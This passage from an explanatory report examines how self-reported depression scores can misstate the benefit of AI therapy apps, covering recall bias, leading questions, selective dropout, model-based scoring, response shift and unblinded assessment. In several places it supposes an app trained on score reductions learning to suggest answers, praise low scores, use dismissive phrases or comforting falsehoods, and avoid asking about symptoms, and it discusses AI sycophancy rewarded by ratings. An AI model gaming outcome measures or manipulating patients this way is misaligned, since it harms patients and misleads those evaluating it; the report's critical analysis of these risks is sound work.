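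The time of day may also affect the score. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that people with higher depression scores used ChatGPT more late at night, but could not establish why. If a patient signs up for a therapy app and fills in the baseline questionnaire at two in the morning, then fills in the final one on a weekday afternoon, the difference in scores will include any effect of the time of day.

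People give extra weight to the end of a period when they rate it from memory. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, asked people to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and to rate the whole procedure afterwards. The later ratings depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes. They hardly depended on length, although some procedures took a few minutes and others more than an hour. In a later randomised trial with Joel Katz, doctors left the instrument in place for a few extra minutes at the end for some patients, which was uncomfortable but less painful. Those patients remembered the procedure as about 10% less unpleasant than the other patients did.

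Suppose a patient with back pain remembers a week as the average of its worst day and its last day. If her daily pain ratings were 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, she would remember the week as 4.5, but if the same ratings came in reverse order, she would remember it as 6. The true average is 4.7 in both cases. A coaching app that talks with her every day could send its weekly question just after the pain has eased.

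Depression over two weeks may not follow the same rule, and the PHQ-9 asks how often symptoms occurred, not how unpleasant the two weeks were. But a patient who can't remember how many nights she slept badly may answer from a general impression, which recent days could strongly influence.

An operator can also exploit chance without influencing anyone's mood or memory. Under the assumptions used for the baseline, asking twice in week eight and keeping the lower score would reduce the week-eight score by another 1.3 points. If the operator also kept the higher of two baseline scores, a patient whose condition had not changed would appear to improve by about 2.5 points.

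### Questions that suggest their answers

A chatbot that asks the nine questions in conversation can change how patients understand them. Even a correct explanation can alter the score if patients hear it at only one assessment. For example, explaining the word "bothered" in week eight but not in week zero could produce a fall in scores like the one in the trial by Young and colleagues.

Asking the questions in conversation does not have to distort the answers much. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), an earlier paper on the HopeBot study, reports that 45% of participants got exactly the same PHQ-9 score from the chatbot as from the form. However, nobody had trained HopeBot to favor lower scores.

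In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot suggests answers. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of a shop robbery and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups answered 25 questions about the video, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

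One group answered in a written survey, and another answered with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The third used a chatbot based on a language model, which Chan and colleagues had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the camera question, this chatbot confirmed the answer, added details about the car and praised their attention. The fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

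| Questions before the test | False memories, same day | False memories, one week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading details. The scripted chatbot did not clearly differ from the survey, so the confirming replies probably did more harm than the chat format. After a week, the group without questions made more mistakes of its own, which narrowed the gap between it and the language-model group from 26 percentage points to 16. The language-model group was still more confident in its false memories.

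A therapy app could ask, "Now that you're sleeping better, how often has sleep been a problem?" The question implies an improvement, much as the camera question implied a car. If the app then praised every low answer, it would also reinforce the answers it had suggested.

It is uncertain how strongly this would affect answers about symptoms. Nora has lived through her bad nights, so she should be harder to mislead about them than someone who once saw a short video of strangers. But the number of bad nights in a fortnight is easy to misremember, and her app has eight weeks to influence her, compared with 10 to 20 minutes in the experiment. If leading remarks lowered one answer in four by one box, her PHQ-9 score would fall by a little over two points. The one-in-four rate is only an illustration, because Chan and colleagues did not study symptoms.

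The chatbot in the experiment had instructions from its developers to confirm people's answers, which most therapy apps presumably lack. But an app rewarded in training when scores fall could learn to do this without being told. Even if a payer requires the exact wording of the nine questions, the operator may still be able to choose what the app says just before them.

### Patients who stop answering

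Suppose 100 patients start treatment and 60 answer the final questionnaire. Those 60 have improved by an average of 6 points, and the other 40 by an average of 1 point. The operator reports an average improvement of 6 points, but the average for all 100 patients is (60 × 6 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 4. Even if all 60 answered accurately, a third of the reported improvement comes from leaving out the other 40.

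Many patients stop answering. Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, analysed two trials of depression apps with 2,201 participants. Half of them, 1,108 people, completed no questionnaire after the baseline. They started out slightly more depressed than the rest, with an average PHQ-9 score of 14.4 compared with 13.9.

Among the people who continued, those whose scores fell by at least five points stopped answering at a 22% lower rate at any given time. This pattern inflates an average, but it may partly come from how Hamitouche and colleagues defined improvement. They compared each person's first score with their last, so people who stayed longer had more time to improve by five points.

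Missing answers can bias a score even when the patients who dropped out looked similar to the others at the start. In *Efficacy of Three Low-Intensity, Internet-Based Psychological Interventions for the Treatment of Depression*, the share of patients with PHQ-9 data fell from 72% to 44% over the trial. The dropouts' baseline scores did not clearly differ from everyone else's, but that doesn't show how they fared afterwards. Dropout also ranged from 24% in one online programme to 63% among patients who had none of the programmes, so comparing the groups could be misleading too.

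Patients seldom say why they stop responding. In *Internet-Delivered Interpersonal Psychotherapy Versus Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, only 30% of participants completed the questionnaire after treatment. Of those who dropped out, 96% gave no reason, and some of the others said they felt too depressed to work on the programme or doubted that it would help.

An operator can influence who answers by choosing whom to remind. Suppose 10 of the 60 patients in the example have not improved at all and would reply only after a reminder. If the app doesn't remind them, the other 50 will report an average fall of 7.2 points. An app that talks with its patients twice a week has plenty of information about who is doing badly.

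Some analyses, by design, leave out patients with missing answers. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen and Hull (2026) studied the day-to-day functioning of Ash users over four weeks. They used paired tests, which compare a person's two answers and so exclude anyone who gave only one. Both authors work for Slingshot AI, which operates Ash.

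Counting silent patients as unchanged would give an average fall of 3.6 points in the example, slightly below the true 4. The operator would then gain by reminding every patient who had improved even a little. It would still gain by not reminding patients who had become worse, because they would be counted as unchanged if they stayed silent.

### Turning an interview into a score

A language model could avoid some of these gaps by estimating how depressed people are from what they say. Most tests of this idea have used interviews in which a clinician asks about each symptom and then rates it. Clinicians often use the Hamilton scale or the Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS), which rates ten symptoms from 0 to 6.

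In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) used 1,602 interviews from drug trials, each about 40 minutes long. Their software transcribes a recording, sorts the transcript by symptom and estimates the ten ratings. On 251 interviews held out of training, its total scores correlated at 0.87 with those of expert reviewers who had listened to the same recordings.

A model's scores can correlate highly with clinicians' scores and still all be too high or too low. Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) found such an offset in *ADAPTS*, which tested five language models on 204 interviews. Correlations with clinicians on a shortened Hamilton scale ranged from 0.80 to 0.85, while the average error ranged from 3.2 to 4.4 points. The models rated insomnia and anxiety too severely. Instructions from experienced clinicians on borderline cases raised the correlation for every model but increased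 the average error for three of the five.

Human raters make mistakes too. Vail and colleagues asked a senior clinician to re-rate the interviews on which the software and the original rater disagreed most. The software's scores differed from the senior clinician's by a total of 22 points, and the original raters' scores differed by 26.

In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o in late 2024 to rate ten patients played by mental health professionals. The model's total scores agreed closely with the scripts, but here too it had trouble with insomnia, which it rated too high in some cases. It also gave every patient a zero for weight loss, including those whose scripts called for a higher score. It added up its own ratings wrongly in 10 of 30 attempts, though ordinary software could do the adding.

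Other systems make errors in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, a GPT model conducted the interview itself, using questions from a short depression scale, and tended to underestimate the risk of depression. A constant error would not affect the measured improvement, but an error that changes during treatment could distort it. Agreement on single interviews cannot rule out a changing error.

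### When an operator scores its own patients

In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), all employees of Slingshot AI, trained a language model to estimate PHQ-9 scores from users' first week of conversations with the company's AI, Ash. This is harder than rating an interview because nobody asks about each symptom in turn. For 422 users whose data they had not used in training, the estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores and were off by an average of 4 points. Tieleman and colleagues note that this average error is close to the five-point change usually considered meaningful.

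The model also pulled scores towards the middle. It placed only one of 29 users with minimal symptoms in the correct severity band and underestimated many severe cases. If an estimate with a correlation of 0.67 is correct on average, it will show each point of difference between a patient and the group's average as only about 0.45 points. A real fall of five points would then look like a fall of about two, so an operator that used the model throughout would understate its results.

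The error reverses if an operator takes the baseline from a questionnaire and the final score from the model. Ash users averaged 16 on the questionnaire. A patient who scored 22 and did not change would get a final estimate of about 18.7, an apparent improvement of 3.3 points. Patients who started with mild symptoms would seem to get worse, so the switch would benefit an operator with many severe cases.

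Tieleman and colleagues compared each person's conversations with a single questionnaire, completed before the first conversation. They did not test whether the model can track changes during treatment, and they call for such a test before anyone uses the model to raise alerts. The model could score people who chat but skip questionnaires, though not people who have left the app.

The model's input included both Ash's and the user's sides of the conversation. This is a risk because, according to earlier work that Tieleman and colleagues cite, many models trained on a well-known set of depression interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted prompts. A scorer with that flaw might give Nora a lower score because her app sounded more cheerful. Even a scorer that read only her words would depend on what the app asked about. If the app stopped asking about sleep, she would have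 fewer occasions to mention her bad nights. An operator that trained its app on such scores could therefore reward it for not asking about symptoms.

Conversations can also reveal mistakes in questionnaire answers. Tieleman and colleagues had another language model search 750 transcripts for contradictions, such as a person reporting no sleep problems on the PHQ-9 and then describing some to Ash. It found direct contradictions of the overall score in 10% of the transcripts, and in a third of those from people who had reported minimal symptoms.

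None of these studies had the therapy model score its own patients before and after treatment. The nearest evidence on such a model's bias comes from models that grade their own writing. In *CLExEval* (2026), a medical model gave its own clinical reasoning an average of 0.88, while other models gave it 0.79. GPT-4o-mini also graded itself higher than its peers did (0.91 versus 0.86). *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites similar findings and recommends grading an AI agent on records in outside systems instead of its own account of its work. An AI therapist would be grading a patient's symptoms rather than its own writing, so the bias might be smaller or absent.

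Using a different model as the scorer does not guarantee a fair comparison between versions of an app. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a language model rated several AI counsellors, and its average rating was within 0.03 points of one human rater's. But it rated two of the counsellors slightly higher than that person did, and a third 0.17 points lower. An operator that used such a scorer to choose between versions could pick one because of the scorer's bias.

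## When treatment changes what an answer means

Suppose an operator sends Nora the nine questions at fixed times, in the same words, and reminds her until she replies. Even if she answers honestly both times, her two scores could still be hard to compare, because eight weeks of therapy may have changed what she means by "trouble sleeping" or "little energy".

A treatment can change what a person's answer means, which researchers call response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than they had before, but in interviews they said it had helped them. Howard and colleagues suspected that the programme had changed the standard by which people judged their own dogmatism.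 *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) later applied the idea to patients adapting to serious illness.

### Three shifts in Nora's answers

Sprangers and Schwartz distinguish three forms of response shift. Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard, reprioritisation is a change in which parts of what is being measured matter most to them, and reconceptualisation is a change in how they define it. Each could lower one of Nora's answers by one box.

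| Form | PHQ-9 item | Week zero | Week eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Trouble sleeping | Any night when she wakes at four counts as bad: "nearly every day" | Only nights when she then lies awake for an hour count: "more than half the days" |
| Reprioritisation | Little interest or pleasure | She judges mainly by her garden, which she no longer enjoys: "more than half the days" | She judges mainly by radio plays, which she has enjoyed all along: "several days" |
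| Reconceptualisation | Tired or little energy | She counts sleepiness and also reluctance to start things: "nearly every day" | She counts only sleepiness, and sees reluctance as a separate problem: "more than half the days" |

Even if her sleep, pleasures and energy stayed the same, these shifts would account for three points of the five-point drop in her score. Pain ratings can shift too. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone who rates their chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the extreme pain of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3.

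A shift can also hide improvement. Another patient may have blamed her exhaustion on her age until therapy taught her that it can be a symptom of depression. She would then start to count it in her answers, and her depression score could rise while she was getting better.

Vanier and colleagues say response shift occurs when the change in a person's condition does not fully explain the change in their score, and they assume the cause is a change in what the questions mean to that person. Response shift is only one source of report inflation, because a patient who lowers her answers out of politeness, or because of other demand characteristics, still understands the questions as she did before.

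### When a changed answer is part of the cure

Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* (2021) that response shift can itself be a benefit of CBT, because CBT tries to change how patients judge their experiences.

The argument is strongest for the item about feeling bad about yourself. In week zero, Nora believes she is a burden to her daughter. By week eight, she has weighed the evidence and no longer believes it. If she sincerely denies feeling worthless, even after careful thought, it is hard to say what remains of the feeling. Low mood and loss of pleasure are similar, because no blood test could show that she was miserable while she felt content. On this view, a mood disorder is partly what the person would sincerely report, so someone whose judgement of her life has changed has partly recovered.

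Even a sincere report can be wrong about the past fortnight, and some parts of depression don't depend on what the patient reports. These include how many hours she sleeps, whether or not she minds, whether she keeps her Thursday walks, and whether she relapses in the spring. Suicide risk is the most serious case. An app could teach a patient to dismiss thoughts of being better off dead as "only thoughts", and she might then score the ninth item lower while in as much danger as before.

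The confusion over the word "bothered" makes the distinction harder to draw. If Nora wakes as often as before but no longer minds, a lower answer is right for a question about burden but wrong for one about frequency. Asking about frequency and burden separately would help. In *An intensive longitudinal study on interpretation issues with the PHQ instructions*, Seizer and Schiepek (2026) had 23 depressed patients report daily whether symptoms were present and how burdensome they were, and complete the PHQ-9 weekly.

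The meaning of a changed answer also depends on what the total is supposed to represent. In *Depression scales are not unidimensional or measurement invariant*, Fried distinguishes two kinds of score. One indicates an underlying disorder that causes the symptoms, as measles causes spots. The other is only a sum of problems. If the PHQ-9 indicates a disorder, an answer that changes while the disorder stays the same is a mistake. If it adds up problems, something Nora no longer considers a problem could reasonably drop out of the sum.

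### Testing whether the relief is real

Two replies from Nora's app show the difference. In one, the app correctly explains that brief waking is a normal part of sleep, and Nora stops worrying about it. The other reply, which the app gives whenever she mentions a bad night, is "but you coped, so it wasn't really a problem". Training has reinforced this phrase because lower scores tend to follow it. Each reply lowers her answer to the sleep question by one point.

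An assessor could ask her again three months after the app has stopped. A better understanding of sleep should remain, while the effect of the phrase may fade once nobody repeats it. This check can be wrong in both directions, because depression often returns after a real recovery and a habit of playing down problems can last for years.

The assessor could also check whether her behaviour has changed. If she is less anxious about her sleep, she might cancel fewer walks and stop going to bed at eight to make up for lost sleep. For one patient this is weak evidence, since people can feel better well before they do more, or do more only because an app keeps prompting them. Across hundreds of patients, a large fall in scores with no change in behaviour would be a reason to doubt the scores.

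Another test is whether Nora would approve of how the change came about if she knew. She would probably be glad to have learned the facts about sleep, but she might well object if she found out that the app used its phrase because the phrase lowered patients' scores. The treatment can also influence her approval, because a patient who has learned to dismiss problems may dismiss this one. It would be better to describe both methods and ask for her view before treatment starts, or to ask patients who have never used the app.

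The tests of lasting change, changed behaviour and endorsement can give different results. Suppose the app tells Nora a comforting falsehood, such as that her daughter has never found her visits tiring. Nora believes it, feels better for years and goes out more, but would be angry if she found out. Her depression has improved, so her score should fall. She would object to the deception, which an accurate measure of depression would not detect. Lasting change and changed behaviour are evidence about her condition, while endorsement bears on whether the operator treated her acceptably.

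### Asking Nora to judge her past, or someone else

Howard and colleagues proposed the then-test to detect a changed standard. Straight after the final questionnaire, the person rates their earlier state again from their present point of view. Suppose Nora scores 16 in week zero and 11 in week eight, and then rates her week-zero self at 14. By her current standard, she has improved by 14 − 11 = 3 points. The other 2 points of her 5-point drop, 16 − 14, would be response shift.

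This works only if she remembers week zero well. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people often reconstruct a past state instead of recalling it. They start from how they are now and adjust for how much they believe they have changed. If Nora assumes that eight weeks of therapy must have helped, she may put her earlier score at 18, and the app would get credit for seven points of improvement on the then-test. An app that keeps telling her how much she has improved would encourage this mistake.

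Then-test questions can also disturb the measurement. Verdam and colleagues cite a randomised study by Nolte and colleagues (2012), in which adding them to the final questionnaire changed people's answers about their present state.

Anchoring vignettes don't rely on memory. At both assessments, Nora reads about an invented woman, Ruth, who wakes at four on ten nights out of fourteen and lies awake for an hour. Nora then rates the seriousness of Ruth's sleep problem from 0 to 10. If her rating drops from 7 to 5, her standard has probably become more lenient, because the description of Ruth hasn't changed.

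The method assumes that people judge themselves and others by the same standard. Depressed people are often harsher on themselves than on others, and correcting this is one of the aims of CBT. If Nora was always fair to Ruth and has only now become fair to herself, her rating of Ruth will not change, and the vignette will not show that her standard for herself has. Nora may also remember her first rating of Ruth and repeat it.

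### Checking whether the items still fit together

The most common statistical test needs no extra questions. It treats depression as a hidden quantity D that influences every item:

answer = intercept + loading × D + chance

The loading is how strongly the item responds to depression, and the intercept sets how high people answer at a given level of depression. Suppose the sleep item has an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 0.25, and the level of depression, D, is 8. The average answer is 0.5 + 0.25 × 8 = 2.5. If therapy lowers the intercept to 0.1, the average answer falls to 2.1 at the same level of depression.

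A questionnaire has measurement invariance over time if its items keep the same relation to the condition. To test this, researchers fit a model to both sets of answers and add requirements one at a time. The items must group together in the same way, then have the same loadings, then the same intercepts, and finally the same amount of chance variation. If a requirement makes the model fit clearly worse, invariance has failed at that step. Verdam and colleagues interpret a changed intercept as recalibration, a changed loading as reprioritisation, and a loading that becomes zero as reconceptualisation.

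The test misses any shift that moves each item in proportion to its loading, which is a serious weakness when the concern is report inflation. Suppose all nine items have a loading of 0.25 and an app leads patients to answer each one 0.2 points lower. The total falls by 1.8 points. The model will attribute this to a drop of 0.8 in D, because a real drop of that size would have lowered all nine answers by the same amount. An app that taught patients to take a brighter view of everything could therefore inflate its results and still pass the test.

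A failed invariance test is also ambiguous. Vanier and colleagues note that changing the order of the questions, or how someone presents them, can break invariance even if patients still understand the questions the same way.

### Findings for depression questionnaires

*Measuring depression over time . . . Or not* (Fried, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) compared answers to four common depression scales at two points in time. None of the scales was invariant, meaning that answers did not relate to depression in the same way at both points. Each scale also measured more than one thing, which casts doubt on adding its items into one total.

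The PHQ-9 was not among those four, and the largest study of it is more reassuring. Stochl, Fried and colleagues (2022) analysed the first ten appointments of 22,362 patients in English psychological therapy services in *On dimensionality, measurement invariance, and suitability of sum scores for the PHQ-9*. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 passed every step of the test, and one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in total scores. Only 6,554 patients had scores for all ten appointments, so the later results come mostly from people who needed longer treatment.

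Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies*, also found invariance in 2,218 therapy patients who answered the GAD-7 and 3,922 who answered the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), a longer depression questionnaire. Their situation is closer to Nora's because they received therapy online.

*Factor structure and measurement invariance across various demographic groups and over time* reports that the PHQ-9 was invariant over three months of treatment in Spanish primary care, and concludes that the changes in score reflected true changes in depression. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a uniform shift in how patients answered all nine questions would have produced the same result.

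*Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample* found that answers at 2, 4, 6 and 12 months were comparable with one another but not with those at baseline. Any before-and-after measure of improvement relies on comparing later answers with the baseline. First answers tend to be unusually high, which might contribute to the mismatch, although that alone need not change how the items relate to one another.

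Response shift sometimes makes a treatment look less effective than it was. In *Response shifts in mental health interventions*, Fokkema, Smits and colleagues (2013) re-analysed BDI answers from an influential American trial of depression treatments. After treatment, patients' answers overstated their depression, so the scores understated their improvement. The shift was more apparent after psychotherapy than after medication. Fokkema and colleagues suggested that patients had become better at assessing their own symptoms.

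*Response Shifts in Depression Intervention for Early Adolescents* (Wu, 2016) found the reverse in 320 young people treated at school. Their scores after treatment were too low, particularly for negative attitudes and performance difficulties, so the treatment looked more effective than it was.

*Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* (Keller, Holtmann and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the idea that patients become better judges. The study followed 224 adolescents in hospital. At the start, their BDI scores correlated at only 0.40 with ratings by clinicians who did not know which version of the trial's light therapy each patient was receiving. Four weeks later, the correlation was 0.72. Part of the increase probably came from a wider spread of scores, but the correlation also rose among patients who were still at least moderately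 depressed. The clinicians' ratings depended largely on interviews with the same patients, so both measures could have shifted together.

Response shift has usually had a small effect on a treatment's overall result. Verdam and colleagues re-analysed trials of online CBT for insomnia and found one response shift, on the item about difficulty staying asleep. It appeared only in the treated group, perhaps because those patients had learned that some waking is normal. Allowing for it reduced the group's improvement from 1.92 to 1.75 standard deviations. If the proportion were the same for Nora, response shift would account for less than half a point of her five-point fall.

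In another trial, of online CBT for people with diabetes and depressive symptoms, low mood became less central to the overall measure in both the treated and the untreated group. Adjusting for this shift slightly increased the treated group's estimated improvement, from 1.51 to 1.58 standard deviations. Because the untreated group also changed, not every shift should be attributed to therapy. In *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) also found shifts in several items among 206 psychiatric outpatients. According to Verdam and colleagues, these shifts did not alter the estimated benefit.

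These figures come from treatments that were not trained on patients' scores. A system rewarded for lower scores might cause larger shifts, all in the same direction.

### An AI system as a colluding clinician

A good clinician checks what a patient reports against other evidence. In *When AI Colludes*, the British psychiatrist Tahseen (2026) gives the example of a patient who faces compulsory detention and plays down psychotic symptoms to stay free. The clinician compares the patient's account with their own observations, relatives' reports and the usual course of the illness. Psychiatrists call it collusion when a clinician accepts an unreliable account without such checks, even if the patient was being honest.

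Tahseen argues that AI systems can do something similar under three conditions:

- nobody has assessed whether the person's input is reliable
- training or product design rewards agreement with that input
- nothing corroborates it

The argument applies least to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, and most to training on people's preferences and to conversations with users. As evidence, Tahseen cites an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. People who leave ratings are not typical users, and the analysis could not confirm that anyone had come to believe something false.

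A therapy app trained on PHQ-9 scores would meet the first and third conditions if nobody checked the answers. The second fits less well, because the app is rewarded for lower scores rather than for agreement. It would therefore benefit from accepting "I slept fine" and questioning "I slept badly", whereas a colluding clinician would accept both. Collusion also concerns an account that is already unreliable when the clinician hears it, but with response shift, the treatment itself may have changed how the patient describes her symptoms.

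Tahseen acknowledges other limits to the comparison. An AI system has no intentions and no professional duty to a particular patient, and the clinician's role is spread across the many people who select and label training data. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Tahseen proposes that clinicians write rules for when a reply should challenge an account that seems distorted, and that developers compare a model's behaviour before and after training on those rules. It is not yet known whether this would make systems safer. Tahseen also says the rules would need outside audits and input from people who have experienced mental illness.

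## How much reported benefit depends on who measures it, and how

A clinician who checks a patient's account against other evidence may reach a different view of how the patient is doing. Similarly, a trial's estimate of a treatment's benefit may depend on who rates the patients and what the raters know. Researchers have studied this for decades in treatments that people deliver, and there are now enough trials of AI therapy to see how far those findings apply to it.

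### Two assessors for the same patients

A blinded assessor does not know which treatment a patient received. To measure how much blinding matters, researchers can have a blinded and an unblinded assessor rate the same patients, then calculate the treatment's benefit from each set of ratings. The patients and the treatment are the same in both calculations, so a consistent difference must come from the assessors.

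Hróbjartsson and colleagues published three analyses of trials of this kind between 2012 and 2014. In all three, unblinded assessors found more benefit than blinded ones. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of such research, gives the main estimates from these analyses.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has recovered, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared odds ratios from unblinded and blinded assessors in 21 trials. The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the control group's. The unblinded odds ratio was on average 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose half of an untreated group is still depressed, so its odds are 1, and blinded assessors find 33% of the treated group still depressed, so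 its odds are 0.5. Unblinded assessors would put the treated group's odds at 0.32, or 24% still depressed, and would count nine more patients in every hundred as recovered.

In the main analysis of 16 trials that used rating scales, unblinded assessors found a benefit 0.23 SD larger than blinded assessors did (interval 0.06 to 0.40). That would be a little over one point on a PHQ-9 with an SD of 5. For the time until an event, such as a relapse, the hazard ratio compares how quickly the event happens in two groups, and the unblinded ratio was 0.73 times the blinded one.

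*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* puts the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. The 68% figure is for scales, and it looks large partly because the benefits were modest. An extra 0.23 SD is 68% of a blinded benefit of about 0.34 SD.

These trials may not be typical, since researchers have more reason to pay for a second assessor when they expect the first to be biased. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three analyses that compared assessors within trials, covering 83 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and found a smaller bias, with a ratio of 0.86. In the example above, that would add three recovered patients per hundred instead of nine.

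### Why a larger study found almost no difference

The MetaBLIND study (Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020) compared whole trials instead of assessors. In meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, it found that the unblinded trials did not report more benefit on average. Pitre and colleagues tabulate adjusted ratios for this comparison, where 1 means no exaggeration. The ratio was 1.04 for unblinded assessors (interval 0.88 to 1.22, 46 meta-analyses) and 0.91 for unblinded patients (interval 0.61 to 1.35, 18 meta-analyses).

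Both designs can be sound and still give different results, because separate trials differ in more than their blinding. A team that can afford blinded assessors may also train its therapists better and recruit patients who have more room to improve. Its trial would then show a larger true benefit, which could hide the exaggeration in the unblinded trials it is compared with.

Mislabeling trials as blinded or unblinded also shrinks the difference between them. Many trial reports don't say whether the assessors were blinded, so reviewers have to guess. If a quarter of the trials in each group are mislabeled, a true ratio of 0.80 will appear as about 0.89. Comparisons between trials also often mix outcomes that leave an assessor a lot of discretion with outcomes that leave none, such as death. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four earlier comparisons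 that mixed the two kinds and got a ratio of 1.01.

Some comparisons between trials do find a difference. Pitre and colleagues pooled 12 such comparisons, covering 1,579 trials, and found a ratio of 0.82 for unblinded assessors. However, they judged nearly all the studies in their review to be at high or probably high risk of bias, mainly because few had adjusted for other differences between trials. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* cites another study of 228 meta-analyses that found exaggerated effects where patients and research teams were not blinded.

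The paired comparisons are better evidence that knowing the treatment can change a rating, because nothing else varies. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to subtract a standard amount from the result of every unblinded trial. But its interval for patients is wide enough to include an exaggeration as large as the one Hróbjartsson and colleagues found for assessors.

### When the assessor is the patient

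On a self-report questionnaire, the patient is the assessor. Blinding her would require a sham treatment that she could not tell from the real one, which is difficult with a therapy chatbot because most people would notice if it offered no therapy.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues also studied trials that compared blinded with unblinded patients. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, they found that unblinded patients' own reports exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 SD. On a PHQ-9 with an SD of 5, that is 2.8 points, more than half of Nora's improvement. The exaggeration was larger in trials of invasive procedures, which may raise stronger hopes than an app does, so 2.8 points is probably too high an estimate for her.

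Some of the 0.56 SD may also reflect real changes in patients' condition. Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, separate two effects of knowing one's treatment. The first is a change in the condition itself. A patient who expects to get better may become less depressed, and one who learns that she is in the control group may be disappointed and feel worse. The second is report inflation, in which a patient with a stake in the result may rate the same condition more favourably. Comparing blinded and unblinded patients measures the two effects together.

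Unblinded patients in control groups also drop out more often than those who receive the treatment, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*. This uneven dropout can bias the comparison.

### Clinicians usually report more benefit than patients

In 2010, Cuijpers and colleagues reported that clinician-rated scales seemed to show larger effects than patients' questionnaires in psychotherapy trials published up to 2009. One might expect the opposite, since patients in these trials almost always know what treatment they are getting.

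Miguel and colleagues, including Cuijpers, repeated the comparison with 91 trials and 7,250 participants. Every trial had measured depression after treatment with at least one self-report questionnaire and at least one clinician-rated scale. Psychotherapy beat the control condition by 0.75 SD on self-report and 0.87 SD on clinicians' ratings.

| Trials compared | How much larger the benefit was on clinicians' ratings | 95% confidence interval |
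|---|---|---|
| All 91 trials | 0.12 SD | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Clinicians blinded | 0.10 SD | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Clinicians unblinded, or blinding not reported | 0.20 SD | −0.03 to 0.43 |
| General adult patients | 0.00 SD | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| Specific groups, such as new mothers or older adults | 0.20 SD | 0.08 to 0.32 |

Self-report gave the smaller effect overall and the same effect among general adults. The average difference would be 0.6 points on a PHQ-9 with an SD of 5, half the size that Miguel and colleagues regard as clinically relevant. Unblinded clinicians may have been slightly more generous than blinded ones, but only 17 trials are classed as unblinded, and 13 of those did not mention blinding.

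Depression itself could explain why patients report less benefit than clinicians do. *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression* describes a common experience in clinics, where people who have long been depressed notice their own improvement later than the clinicians who see them regularly. The choice of scale also matters. When Miguel and colleagues looked only at trials that used both the self-reported BDI and the clinician-rated Hamilton scale, the difference between patients' and clinicians' ratings of benefit shrank to 0.04 SD.

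This is good evidence against dismissing self-reports as inflated by default, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because even a blinded clinician's rating depends largely on what the patient says. The therapists in these trials were also human, and no training algorithm was adjusting what they said to lower their patients' scores.

### Developers who test their own treatments

Researcher allegiance is a researcher's preference for one of the treatments in a trial, often because they developed it. Munder and colleagues (2013) reviewed 30 meta-analyses of psychotherapy research and found a correlation of about 0.26 between allegiance and results that favoured the preferred treatment. Some of that correlation may not be due to bias, since people tend to develop and prefer treatments that work.

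Allegiance can bias results even when the scoring is honest. A team that believes in its treatment may train its own therapists more thoroughly, choose a weak comparison or lose interest in publishing a disappointing result, and a blinded assessor would not prevent any of these.

Developers run much of the research on AI therapy. Two employees of the company that sells Ash, for example, wrote the four-week study of its users' day-to-day functioning. Universities have a milder form of this conflict of interest. Therabot, a therapy chatbot, came out of Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (VTDigger, *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?*, 2026), and Dartmouth researchers conducted its first clinical trial.

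### What a waiting list leaves in the result

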